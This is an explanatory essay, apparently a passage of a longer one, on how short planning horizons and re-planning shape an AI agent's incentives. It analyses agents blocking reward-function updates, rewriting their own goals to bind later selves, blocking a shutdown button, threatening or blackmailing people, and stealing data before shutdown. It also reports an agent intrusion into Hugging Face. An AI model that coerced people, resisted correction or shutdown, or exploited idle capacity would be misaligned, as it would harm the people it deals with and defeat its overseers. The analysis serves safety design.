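| 1 day | Sells on the first day | Sells on the first day |
| 3 days | Never sells | Sells within three days |
| 6 days | Never sells | Never sells |

An agent with a one-day horizon can't plan to make the sale later, so it takes the sale's 5 points over the 1 point from a day's work. With a six-day horizon, six days' work is worth more than the sale, so a sophisticated agent that expects to keep working does so.

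The terms "naive" and "sophisticated" come from research on human procrastination. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes someone who has to miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order, and she gives future losses half the weight of present ones. If she is naive, she goes to the first film because missing next week's feels like a loss of only 2.5. She reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays and misses the best film. If she is sophisticated, she realises that she would put the report off on the third Saturday, so she writes it on the second.

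In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, she has a coupon for just one of the four films. The naive person gives in on the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated person predicts that she would give in then, which makes waiting less attractive on the second Saturday. That in turn makes waiting less attractive on the first, so she uses her coupon right away on the film worth 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in their model a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. The model requires the person to act exactly once by a set date, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the factory agent, but there too the sophisticated version acts sooner than the naive one.

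Their work also shows that naivety doesn't always lead to delay. People who favour the present tend to put off immediate costs and to take immediate rewards too soon. If the factory agent gave half weight to every day after today, it would value selling now at 5, selling tomorrow at 3.5 and selling on the third day at 4, so it would sell now whether or not it was naive. It would postpone endlessly only if the later days in its planning window counted as much as the present one, or nearly as much.

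Freeman, an economist at Simon Fraser University, shows that people's behaviour can reveal whether they are naive or sophisticated. An extra opportunity to complete a task can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier, even if neither uses it. In principle, overseers could look for a similar difference in an AI agent's choices about harmless tasks.

The usual receding-horizon loop and Holtman's short-time-horizon agent are both naive, because they choose each sequence of actions as if they would carry out all of it. A more capable agent might become sophisticated by learning from its own records. If it had planned to sell but worked on each of the past hundred days, it would naturally predict that it will work tomorrow too. Once it plans on that basis, it values waiting at 3 points and sells for 5, so its long record of good behaviour would lead it to cause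 the harm.

### Binding or rewriting the later self

Strotz described two strategies for people who know they will abandon their plans. In consistent planning, a person considers only plans they will follow, as the sophisticated agent does above. In precommitment, they arrange in advance that their later self either has to follow the plan or is penalized for abandoning it. His examples of precommitment include savings clubs with poor rates of return and his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

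The factory agent could commit itself by scheduling a program to sell the machines on day three, whatever it prefers by then. The agent values that plan at 7 points today. If it otherwise expects to sell today, for 5, it would give up up to 2 points to set the program up. With a six-day horizon, a sophisticated agent that can't bind itself never sells and expects 6 points. If it can bind itself, it can work for five days and have the program sell on the sixth, for 10. The ability to commit therefore brings the harm back at a horizon where foresight alone would have prevented it.

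A naive agent has no motive to commit itself to a plan, because it expects to carry out the plan anyway. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of human behavior, the chance to commit never affects naive people, provided they don't bind themselves when indifferent. Sophisticated agents have a motive to commit, but uncertainty weakens it. Strotz thought people commit themselves less often than his theory would suggest because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, and will give something up to keep their options open.

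An agent that can edit its own code could rewrite the planner its later self will use. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

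- A realistic agent predicts how a change to itself would alter its later actions, and judges the results by its present goals. It makes only harmless changes.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goals but overlooks the effect of self-modification on its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.
- A hedonistic agent judges each outcome by whatever goals it will have after the change. Its best move is to give itself a goal that every outcome satisfies.

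For example, a chess program might discover a command for replacing its goal with one that always gives full marks. A hedonistic program would use the command, but a realistic one would leave its goal alone because it predicts that the change would make it win fewer games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise concludes that an agent will not choose to change either its utility function, which scores outcomes, or the way it discounts time.

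These conclusions don't carry over to an agent with a moving window. Everitt and colleagues assume a constant discount factor, so the later self in their model wants what the present self wants. With a moving window, the later self will count days that the present self ignores. A realistic agent then has a reason to change its later self, because it wants its future versions to work towards what it wants now. Omohundro gave the same reason for leaving the later self alone.

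The factory agent would want to replace its moving window with a fixed deadline at the end of day three, so that its later self sells the machines on schedule. It would have no reason to want a longer horizon, because it gives no weight to anything after that day. A short horizon can therefore give an agent a motive to remove the re-planning that kept it from doing harm, though it doesn't by itself give the agent a motive to become far-sighted.

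A one-day horizon removes this motive entirely, because the agent gives no weight today to what it does tomorrow. But an agent with that horizon sells the machines on the first day. It also has no reason to avoid changes that would damage it tomorrow, so it may rewrite itself carelessly or for a small immediate gain. A one-day horizon also doesn't help with a hedonistic agent. As Everitt and colleagues define it, such an agent already uses its new goal to evaluate the action that installs that goal, so it benefits from the rewrite within the same step.

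With longer horizons, designers could try to keep the agent from taking its own time inconsistency into account. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes agents that consider their time inconsistency from agents that ignore it, in settings where users may update the reward function. In its running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid and earns reward for bringing diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Suppose the agent judges the future by its present reward function, and its users are about to change that function so that rocks count instead. An agent that considers its time inconsistency predicts that it will soon be collecting rocks, which its present function scores badly, so it has a reason to block the update. An agent that ignores its time inconsistency plans as if it will go on collecting diamonds.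 The update doesn't change the value of its plans, so it has no reason to block the update or bring it about.

The inconsistency in that case comes from a change in the reward function rather than from a moving window, as in the factory, but designers face a similar choice. A factory agent that ignores its inconsistency keeps postponing the sale and doesn't try to bind its later self. However, it also acts on false predictions about its own behaviour, so it might hire a lorry every day for a sale that never takes place. Designers would also have to keep those predictions false as the agent became better at modelling everything else in the factory, including the effects of its own past decisions.

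## Threats by an agent that cannot bind its future choices

Whether a threat works depends on what the victim expects the threatener to do. Suppose the factory agent demands floor space from another department and threatens to wipe that department's order records if it refuses. The agent wants the space and has no use for wiping the records. If the department refuses and the agent plans afresh, the agent has to decide whether wiping them is still worthwhile.

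The argument that re-planning protects people from coercion runs as follows:

1. A person gives in to a threat only if they think the punishment is likely enough.
2. Once the person has refused, punishing them costs the agent something and gains it nothing.
3. An agent that chooses afresh at that point therefore doesn't punish.
4. A person who knows this refuses, and an agent that expects a refusal has no reason to make the threat.

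Game theorists developed this reasoning for human opponents. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, since a threat they would rather not carry out is more convincing if they have no choice. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions the standard example from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

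### A worked threat

In a constructed example, an agent makes a demand, a person complies or refuses, and after a refusal the agent chooses whether to punish.

| Outcome | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| The person complies | 4 | −4 |
| The person refuses and the agent does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The person refuses and the agent punishes | −1 | −10 |

If the person refuses, the agent gets 0 by doing nothing or −1 by punishing, so it does nothing. A person who knows the agent's design expects this and refuses. If the agent could bind itself to punish, the person would give in, to lose 4 rather than 10, and the agent would gain 4.

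A person who is unsure whether the agent will punish them must weigh a certain loss of 4 from complying against a possible loss of 10 from refusing. Complying is the better choice if they think the chance of punishment is above 0.4.

In another pair of strategies, the agent plans to punish any refusal and the person complies. Neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, and the agent loses nothing by planning to punish because it never has to do it. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, now called subgame perfection, which requires each player's strategy to be the best choice from every point the game could reach, including points nobody expects to reach. The plan to punish fails this test because the agent would do better to drop it after a refusal.

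An agent that re-plans at every step applies a version of this test to itself. In the previous section, re-planning changed nothing for an agent with consistent preferences, on the assumption that the agent's surroundings respond only to what it does. But a person who can predict the agent also responds to what it would do. The agent can then benefit most from being known for a plan that includes a step it wouldn't choose when the time came, and re-planning removes that step.

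The argument also applies to agents with long horizons. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) reaches the same conclusion about an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with no limit on its foresight. In its two-period game, the AGI threatens to punish a player called Alice if she chooses to be mean rather than nice. Once she has been mean, punishing her would only use up resources, and Alice realises this in advance, so the threat fails. But shortening the horizon does affect whether the argument's premises hold, and it doesn't always help.

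### When punishment pays or costs nothing

The second premise fails if the agent gains from carrying out the punishment. Suppose that after a refusal the agent can take the floor space by force, for a net gain of 2, while the department loses 10. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead would do this, so its threat is credible and the department gives up the space, losing 4 instead of 10.

A punishment makes a poor threat, though, if the agent always gains by carrying it out. As Miller and colleagues point out, a blackmailer's victim should believe that the harm will follow if, and only if, they don't comply. If the agent gained 1 point by wiping the records whatever the department did, it would wipe them even if the department complied. The department would lose 14 by complying and 10 by refusing, so it would refuse. The agent would then wipe the records simply because it gains by doing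 so. The next section covers this kind of harm, which needs no threat.

A short horizon can also remove an agent's reason not to punish. Much of the harm an agent suffers from punishing someone comes later, for example when angry operators restrict its access. If all of it falls outside the planning window, the agent counts its loss as 0 instead of 1. It is then indifferent between punishing and doing nothing, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. A person who doesn't know the tie-breaking rule might put the chance of punishment at one half and give in, since that is above the threshold of 0.4.

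Delayed harm makes this worse. Suppose an agent with a ten-day window has already scheduled the wipe for day twenty. If the department refuses, the agent has no reason to cancel, because day twenty is still outside its window, and it will leave the wipe in place for now if cancelling takes any effort. An agent that looked thirty days ahead would cancel at once if the wipe would lower its score by a point. The short-horizon agent may cancel later, when day twenty enters its window, but only if it still can. It also has no reason to cancel after the department complies, which makes complying less attractive.

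### The boxed agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent with the same indifference. The agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. By the time anything it has said can affect the outside world, its rewards for that episode are already fixed, so it gains nothing by seeking power there. Its planning horizon is the end of the episode, which gets closer with each step, rather than a window that moves forward as the agent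 acts.

Cohen and colleagues still consider blackmail a serious concern. BoMAI could threaten damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. It would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care about the outside world.

They don't think this is extremely dangerous, for two reasons. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator knowingly or unknowingly does after leaving. An operator who receives a threat can therefore avoid the harm by doing nothing outside, so "a credible threat could hardly be made". Second, they think an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible thing BoMAI could threaten.

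The first reason depends on the sealed room, not on the agent's unwillingness to punish, so it wouldn't protect the department from the factory agent, which can send messages and run programs without anyone's help. It also requires the operator to recognise the threat and then do nothing that BoMAI could have influenced, which is difficult if earlier conversations have shaped the operator's intentions. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, BoMAI probably becomes indifferent to outside power in the long run, but they discuss blackmail only informally. The algorithm also requires far too much computation to run, so nobody can test the argument on BoMAI itself.

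### Devices that punish without a further choice

The third premise assumes that the agent still has a choice when the person refuses. Precommitment, described in the previous section, can remove that choice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible if others believe it will hold. One of the paper's examples is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Such a system deters attackers because it leaves little chance to reconsider the launch, but this also makes a false alarm extremely dangerous.

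Suppose the agent in the worked example can build a device that automatically punishes any refusal. If building it takes 1 point from the agent and the person is certain to comply, the agent gains 3 points overall. If the person refuses anyway with probability r, the agent's expected gain is 4(1−r) − r − 1, which is positive when r is below 0.6. An agent that re-plans at every step would build the device, because building it is the best choice at that step.

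A short horizon prevents this only if the gain comes after the horizon ends. If the agent needs one step to build the device, one to show it to the person and one to collect, a three-step horizon is long enough to include the gain. With a two-step horizon, the agent sees the downside of building the device but not the gain, so it doesn't build it.

The agent must also be unable to switch the device off. Otherwise it will do so after a refusal, to avoid losing the point it would lose by punishing, and a person who knows this will refuse. Designers could therefore require that the agent, or preferably its overseers, can always cancel anything the agent has started. This helps only if the person deciding whether to refuse knows about it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that people also have a reason to remove human control, because some commitments are credible only if they are delegated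 to machines and no human can intervene.

Software offers several ways to build such a device. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes how one agent could promise another a payment by writing a smart contract, a blockchain program that the other agent can check. The paper predicts a market incentive to build such tools because they make agreements easier. A similar contract could reward someone for carrying out a punishment. The paper also notes that commitments that depend on changing an agent's weights are limited, because the agent's user can shut it down.

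A second agent could also act as the device. Holtman points out that an agent with safety interlocks, which stop it under set conditions, is unlikely to copy them into any sub-agent it builds, because they would not help it earn reward. The same reasoning applies to a short horizon or a re-planning loop. An agent that might never punish anyone itself could therefore build a simpler program that always does.

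Miller and colleagues consider an agent that changes its own goals instead. In the worked example, it could give itself a penalty of 2 points for any threat it fails to carry out. After a refusal, it would lose 1 point by punishing and 2 by doing nothing, so it would punish. Re-planning doesn't prevent this, because each new plan uses the new goals. The change helps the agent only if others can at least partly observe it. The previous section described which agents would want to change their goals.

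The agent may not need a separate commitment device if a single step is long enough. Suppose each step lasts a day and the agent can run any script it writes. One script could send the demand in the morning, wait for an answer and wipe the records in the evening if none arrives. The agent chooses the demand and the punishment together, with no chance to reconsider in between, so even an agent with a one-step horizon could make a credible threat. Re-planning protects against this only if the agent has to choose again between the refusal and the punishment. Designers would therefore need to limit scripts with delayed or conditional effects as well as the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

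### Bluffing

An agent that would never punish anyone can still threaten to. If making the threat has no downside for the agent and the person might believe it, the bluff has a positive expected value, and the reward may arrive within a very short planning horizon.

The larger the threatened harm, the less likely it has to seem for a bluff to work. In the worked example, the person does better to comply if they put the chance of punishment above 0.4. If the harm from punishment were 1,000 instead of 10, that threshold would fall to 0.004. Miller and colleagues discuss an extreme version called Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens a harm so enormous that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would make the victim pay. It may be hard to convince a frightened person that the risk is small enough to ignore.

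To dismiss a threat safely, the person has to know that the agent re-plans, that it hasn't set up a device to bind itself to the threat, that the punishment wouldn't benefit it, and that it is running the planner its makers describe. Leskelä doubts that advanced AI systems built by today's methods will be easy to understand, even for one another. She points out that after years of effort, researchers still mostly don't understand how the 302 neurons of a small worm work together. She worries that opaque systems will struggle to make honest commitments, but opacity also makes it harder for a victim to recognise a bluff.

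Holtman's paperclip agent shows how a re-planning agent could come to make a threat. It considers threatening to kill people unless they help it. The agent has three interlocks, which stop it if someone presses a button, if it has run for a set time, or if the total reward it expects exceeds a limit. Its planning world leaves these interlocks out, so it has no direct reason to protect itself from the button. It still has an indirect reason to block the button, because doing so makes the threat more likely to work.

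Holtman describes two cases. If the agent predicts that its overseers will always reach the button first, it has no incentive to try to control the button. If it finds a plan with a good chance of success, the expected reward may be so high that the third interlock stops the agent before it takes the first step, but if the interlock does not stop it, the agent has become unsafe.

This agent has an infinite planning horizon, and Holtman doesn't analyse coercion by his short-time-horizon agent. A short-horizon agent would ignore paperclips that people make after its horizon ends, but it would still count those they could make before then. The agent in the example already re-plans at each step, yet Holtman still expects it to consider threats. He doesn't ask whether it would carry out the killings if people refused. To make the threat, it only needs to predict that they will give in.

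Designers could try to change that prediction. Holtman suggests editing the agent's planning world so that people there have weapons or allies that real people lack, which would make the agent less willing to start a fight. The same edit might lead it to expect people to refuse its threats. But he warns that making the simulated people stronger could backfire in another of his designs, which lets people update the agent's reward function.

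Penalties could also deter bluffing, but a short horizon limits their effect. If the company deducts 5 points for every threat, the agent no longer gains from a bluff worth 4 points. But an agent that looks ten days ahead ignores the penalty if the company takes a month to investigate before deducting the points.

### Reputation

An agent might also punish one person to influence the next. *Conditional Recall* (2025), citing the economists Kreps and Wilson, notes that reputation works only when monitoring is accurate and players are patient. An agent with a short horizon is not patient enough unless its encounters are close together.

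Suppose the agent makes the same demand of a different person every five days. Each person knows how it treated the others and complies only if it has punished every refusal so far. If someone refuses today (day 1), the agent loses 1 point today by punishing them but gains 4 points on day 6, when the next person complies. An agent with a five-day planning window counts only the loss and doesn't punish, while one with a six-day window expects a net gain of 3 points and does.

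This kind of reputation can survive with a moving window when it would collapse under a fixed deadline. In 1978 Selten analysed a chain store that faces a known number of competitors, one after another. The store has no reason to fight the last one, because there is no one left to deter. The last competitor will therefore enter the market whatever happened earlier, so the store has no reason to fight the one before it either, and so on back to the first. An agent with a moving six-day window never reaches a last encounter. There is always another person to deter within the window, so the agent always has a reason to punish, and people who realise this comply. In this respect, a thirty-day contract with a known end could be safer than a moving six-day window, as long as everyone reasons as Selten's competitors do.

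A software agent that deals with hundreds of people an hour could have many encounters within even a few minutes, so its planning horizon has to be short compared with the time between encounters. Miller and colleagues mention that reputation is weaker for an agent that can visibly change its own goals. Such an agent has less to lose from breaking its word, because it can regain trust by changing its goals, so others have less reason to rely on its record.

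### The cost to promises

An agent that can't commit to a threat can't commit to a promise either. Suppose a supplier can do a favour that gains the factory agent 4 points and loses the supplier 1, and the agent promises to give the supplier 2 points afterwards. Once the agent has the favour, handing over the points would gain it nothing within its planning window, so it doesn't. A supplier that foresees this won't do the favour. With a binding contract, the agent would have gained 2 points and the supplier 1.

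Miller and colleagues describe the same problem in their game with Alice, where the AGI promises her a reward for being nice but has no reason to give it once she has been nice. Leskelä describes a similar problem between countries. According to a standard view in international relations, countries struggle to avoid war indefinitely, even when they would prefer peace, mainly because they cannot reliably commit to peace agreements.

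Extortion often depends on promises too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. If an agent can't make that commitment, victims may refuse to pay even after it has locked their data. The inability to promise therefore gives people some protection when the harm comes before the demand.

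Tools that let agents make promises can also let them make threats. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews research on programs that can read one another's source code before they act. Such programs can cooperate fully even if they meet only once, because each can make its behaviour depend on the other's code. Early versions were fragile because they required the code to match exactly. Later work found that letting agents simulate each other can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also make new threats possible that leave the agents worse off. Other researchers are looking for restricted kinds of commitment that are guaranteed not to harm anyone involved.

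Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the most direct case for letting a machine bind itself. Their robot aims to increase people's power, defined as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. People can plan better if they know how the robot will respond, including what it won't do, so the robot makes binding commitments when it can. In a simplified model with one perfectly rational person, they prove that the robot does at least as well by committing at the start to the policy it would have judged best anyway.

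In another of their models, the robot commits to obeying an order after a set number of confirmations. The person gives a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and values a result slightly less for each step of delay, with a discount factor of 0.99. Under their formula, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is about 0.89 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so the robot asks once. It does this even though it is perfectly impatient, counting only the person's power at the next stage. But that power already includes what the person can achieve later, so the robot isn't short-sighted in the sense the safeguard requires.

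Without the commitment, a robot that decided afresh after each confirmation might keep asking for another. Heitzig and Potham note that delaying an irreversible order preserves the person's chance to change their mind. They prove these results only for small, stylised models and leave experiments to later work. They also expect the robot to prevent people from destroying it in most cases, so a robot willing to make helpful commitments may still resist some forms of human control.

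When a promise matters to an ordinary business, people can make it on the agent's behalf. The factory's owners could sign the contract with the supplier and pay the 2 points themselves, whatever the agent preferred by then. The agent would still get the favour, but it would not have a commitment tool it could use for threats. But a person would have to approve each agreement, which would be slow for an agent that makes hundreds of small deals a day.

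## Harm from spare time and spare capacity

Re-planning keeps the factory agent from selling its machines only because another day's work always adds a point. A short horizon likewise rules out many schemes only because preparing them takes time away from work that earns reward. Both protections weaken when the agent has slack, which is time, computing power or resources within its planning horizon that it does not need for its assigned task. For example, an agent has slack in the afternoon if it fills the day's orders by noon, and all day if it needs only a tenth of its processors.

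Spare time and capacity can lead to harm in three ways. A fast agent can fit a long scheme into a short period, an idle agent loses nothing by preparing harm, and an agent that has finished its task may keep using up resources to make sure it has finished.

### Many actions in a short time

A newcomer to an online forum on AI alignment once proposed an agent with a strict time limit. It would maximise the money in a bank account for one day, then maximise the probability of switching itself off. Satellites or space probes would jointly determine when the day was over. The newcomer accepted that the agent might do a lot of damage in that day, deceive people or hide copies of itself, but argued that it probably wouldn't end the world, because neither the agent nor its copies would have a reason to pursue money after the deadline.

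According to one reply to a question about short planning horizons, a very long horizon is best if an agent has the right goals. Shortening the horizon makes the agent worse, because it becomes willing to destroy resources for short-term prosperity. A factory agent that plans one day ahead might run its machines without oil if they wouldn't fail until next week, causing damage without any long-range scheme. With a short enough horizon, the agent is too short-sighted to be very destructive, but how short depends on its abilities. A very capable agent might do great damage within hours, and even a horizon of seconds is risky, according to the reply.

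A hypothetical manager who makes one decision a minute makes 480 in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes ten actions a second takes 864,000 in 24 hours, and the manager would need 1,800 working days, or about seven years, to match that number. Speed doesn't shorten every delay, since suppliers still take days to deliver and people take time to trust someone, but a scheme that runs entirely through computers has few such delays.

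In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluators at METR, calls the hack "multi-day". An intrusion of that length would fit within a one-month planning horizon.

Designers could measure the planning horizon in actions instead of hours, so that it would cover less time for a faster agent. But when each window ended, the agent would start another from where it had left off. A cap on the total number of actions is stricter because the agent has to stop when it reaches the cap.

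In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes a cap of this kind as a basis for regulation. Existing rules often judge an AI model by how much computation was used to train it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami objects that agents get much of their planning ability from computation they do while running. Limiting that computation would be hard because agents can reuse the results of earlier runs and several copies can search in parallel.

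Osogami proposes that developers first exclude inherently dangerous actions, so that each remaining action is harmless by itself in a normal situation. Regulators would then extend the permitted sequences one action at a time, letting an agent take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low risk. An agent that hasn't finished by then could consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software or dealings with people, and not internal reasoning steps.

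The cap works well against fast agents. An agent that is allowed fifty actions on its own and takes ten a second has to wait for a person after five seconds. Osogami intends the scheme to slow the growth of autonomous abilities.

The weak point is the inference from T−1 actions to T. In the earlier scheme with four steps of preparation, perhaps no sequence of four actions does any harm and the fifth action does all of it. Tests of shorter sequences would then give no warning. Such tests would also be incomplete, since an agent with 20 possible actions can combine them into about 10 trillion sequences of ten. Osogami acknowledges that length does not directly measure risk, and claims only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length.

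The evidence also has to hold whatever state the world is in when the sequence starts. Osogami argues that the starting state may not matter much in practice, but it would matter a great deal if the agent's ordinary work had already given it sole control of the supplier accounts. The count of actions can also mislead if one action starts a script that performs a thousand more.

Several agents can get around a cap that applies to each one separately, so Osogami would apply the cap to the whole network of their actions. A central controller could keep the count, and agents without one would have to tell each other what they had done. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance, and leaves open how to make agents reliably halt at the limit.

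### Idle time and the price of waiting

The cap limits how much an agent can do, but not what it does with the actions it has left after finishing its work. Suppose a harmful act would earn the agent B points once, and the agent can choose when to do it. It can act now, or work for one more step, earn w points, and act after that. While it waits, there is a probability h that it will lose the opportunity, for example because the operators close a loophole. The two options are worth:

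- B if the agent acts now;
- w + (1−h)B if it waits one step.

Waiting is better when w is greater than hB. In the example of the machines that the agent always plans to sell later, w is 1 and B is 5, so waiting is better if h is below 0.2. If there is no work left, w is 0 and acting at once is better if h is above 0. For example, if h is 0.01, acting now is worth 5 points and waiting is worth 4.95.

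| Reward for a step of work | Value of the harmful act | Waiting pays if the risk of losing the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 per cent |
| 1 | 100 | 1 per cent |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 per cent |
| 0 | Any amount | Never |

The formula leaves out what the agent could still earn by honest work after losing its chance. If that amount is W, waiting is the better choice when w is greater than h(B−W). In the earlier three-day example W is 2, which raises the limit from 20 per cent to about 33 per cent. An idle agent has no such work, so W is also 0.

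Giving an agent plenty of work doesn't protect against harm it can do at the same time with spare capacity. Selling the machines ends all further work, but copying customer records to an outside server may need only some unused processors. The agent then earns w whether it copies the records now or later, so w doesn't affect its choice of when to copy them, and it acts at once if waiting carries any risk.

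An idle agent also gives up no points by preparing. The earlier scheme, with four steps of preparation and a prize of 1.2 points a step, scored more than working only when the agent's horizon reached 25 steps. If there is no work in the window, a five-step horizon is enough, even for a prize of 0.1 points a step, which a busy agent would never pursue.

One remedy is to break ties in favor of inaction, so that the agent does nothing whenever doing nothing scores as well as any alternative. This prevents harm that gains the agent nothing, such as punishing someone when the consequences fall outside its planning horizon. It also keeps an idle agent waiting, but only if waiting carries no risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing the opportunity makes acting score higher than waiting, so the agent acts.

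Designers could instead give the agent a small reward for each idle step. With a 1 per cent risk, 0.06 points a step would be enough to make it put off an action worth 5 points, but an action worth 1,000 points would require about 10 points a step. Even a large enough reward only delays the harm, and an agent with a fixed deadline would still act at the end.

Switching the agent off once it finishes its task removes the slack that follows, but an agent that expects the shutdown knows that its opportunity to do harm will end with the task. At the last step of work h is 1, so the agent gains by waiting only if w is greater than B. If finishing the last part earns 1 point and a theft earns 5, the agent steals before it finishes. It may also leave the last part until just before the deadline to keep its afternoon free. A reward for finishing early would discourage that, because each idle minute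 before the end would lower the agent's score. Combining shutdown with this reward works best when the harm would take longer than the time the agent could save up.

### Checking a finished task

An agent may also be unsure whether its task is done. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, making more certain that there are ten always serves its goal better than stopping. Bostrom worries that it could redirect most resources to infrastructure for checking, harming people in the process.

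Suppose the factory agent is 99 per cent sure that it has made the parts for today's order, and each recount halves its remaining doubt. The first recount adds half a percentage point to its confidence, the second adds a quarter, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Using inaction as the tie-break doesn't help because recounting always adds some confidence, so it never ties with doing nothing.

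A small penalty for each recount would stop the excessive recounting. If a correct order is worth 1 point and each recount loses 0.001 points, only the first three recounts are worth doing. The penalty also has to apply to any other systems the agent directs, or the agent will have them do the counting.

Time limits can help too, depending on how designers set them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own thinking, since that would delay the milk. But after delivering it, the agent could still use any amount of resources to confirm the delivery. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent does after the deadline can affect whether it succeeded. The time-limited agent from the forum has a similar problem at the end of its day, when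 it starts to maximise the probability of switching itself off. That goal sets no limit on how certain it should be, so the agent might first disable anything that could switch it on again.

A goal that repeats might also limit how much an agent checks its work. Suppose an agent has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. It could take over the planet to recount this year's paperclips, but people might resist, which could disrupt next year's production. After thousands of recounts, the risk of disruption would be much greater than the chance of a miscount.

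However, the argument works only if the agent cares about next year. An agent with a one-week window counts the slight gain in certainty now but ignores production it might lose after that week. A short horizon therefore limits how long the agent keeps checking a particular result, but it also removes a reason to avoid drastic ways of checking.

### Agents that settle for enough

All these agents are maximisers, which have a use for slack whenever it can raise their score even a little. A satisficer instead stops once its result is good enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes one whose score is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is an expected score of 9. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, it has reached its target and has no need to make more or to count them again.

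A satisficer treats all actions that keep its expected score at 9 or above as equally acceptable, so designers can use inaction as a tie-break by telling the agent to do nothing whenever that meets the threshold. Without this rule, a satisficer that has reached its target has no reason either to do harm or to avoid it.

Armstrong doubts that an agent able to improve itself would remain a satisficer. A maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer on any score, except where others penalise agents for being maximisers. If a satisficer needs a complicated strategy to reach its target, it may find it easier to turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the strategy. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to ban every version of this change. One commenter on his post adds that a satisficer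 that can't change its own code could build a maximiser instead.

An agent sometimes has to change itself to reach its target, though another commenter asks why one that already expects to reach it would bother. In an example from the same discussion, Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect an average of 9, so she can reach her target only by rewriting herself.

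The example is contrived, as the commenter who offers it admits, but it involves the same conflict as a moving window. Sally's later self would settle for something that doesn't satisfy her present self, so her present self has a reason to bind her later self.

Part of the danger comes from setting the target as an expected score. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gives an expected score of 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept the gamble. As a commenter points out, an agent that gave no credit for any paperclip after the ninth would reject it and make nine. But Armstrong classes that agent as a maximiser with a bounded score, and such an agent might count its paperclips obsessively.

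A follow-up post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, explains that satisficers can become maximisers because any policy a maximiser would choose is also acceptable to a satisficer. It describes an agent that keeps its expected score within a set range, so that the most extreme policies score too high to be acceptable. *Defining a limited satisficer* adds that a properly limited satisficer would not effectively help a maximiser with the same goal, effectively resist an agent trying to minimise that goal, or have large impacts for small gains. It leaves an example of such an agent to a later post.

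Aspiration-based designs give the agent an exact target for its expected total score. The agent works out the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each state. If its target lies between them, it picks one action that would lead to an expected total at or below the target and another that would lead to one at or above it. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. It then sets a new target for the next state and repeats the process. This algorithm provably achieves the target on average if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable.

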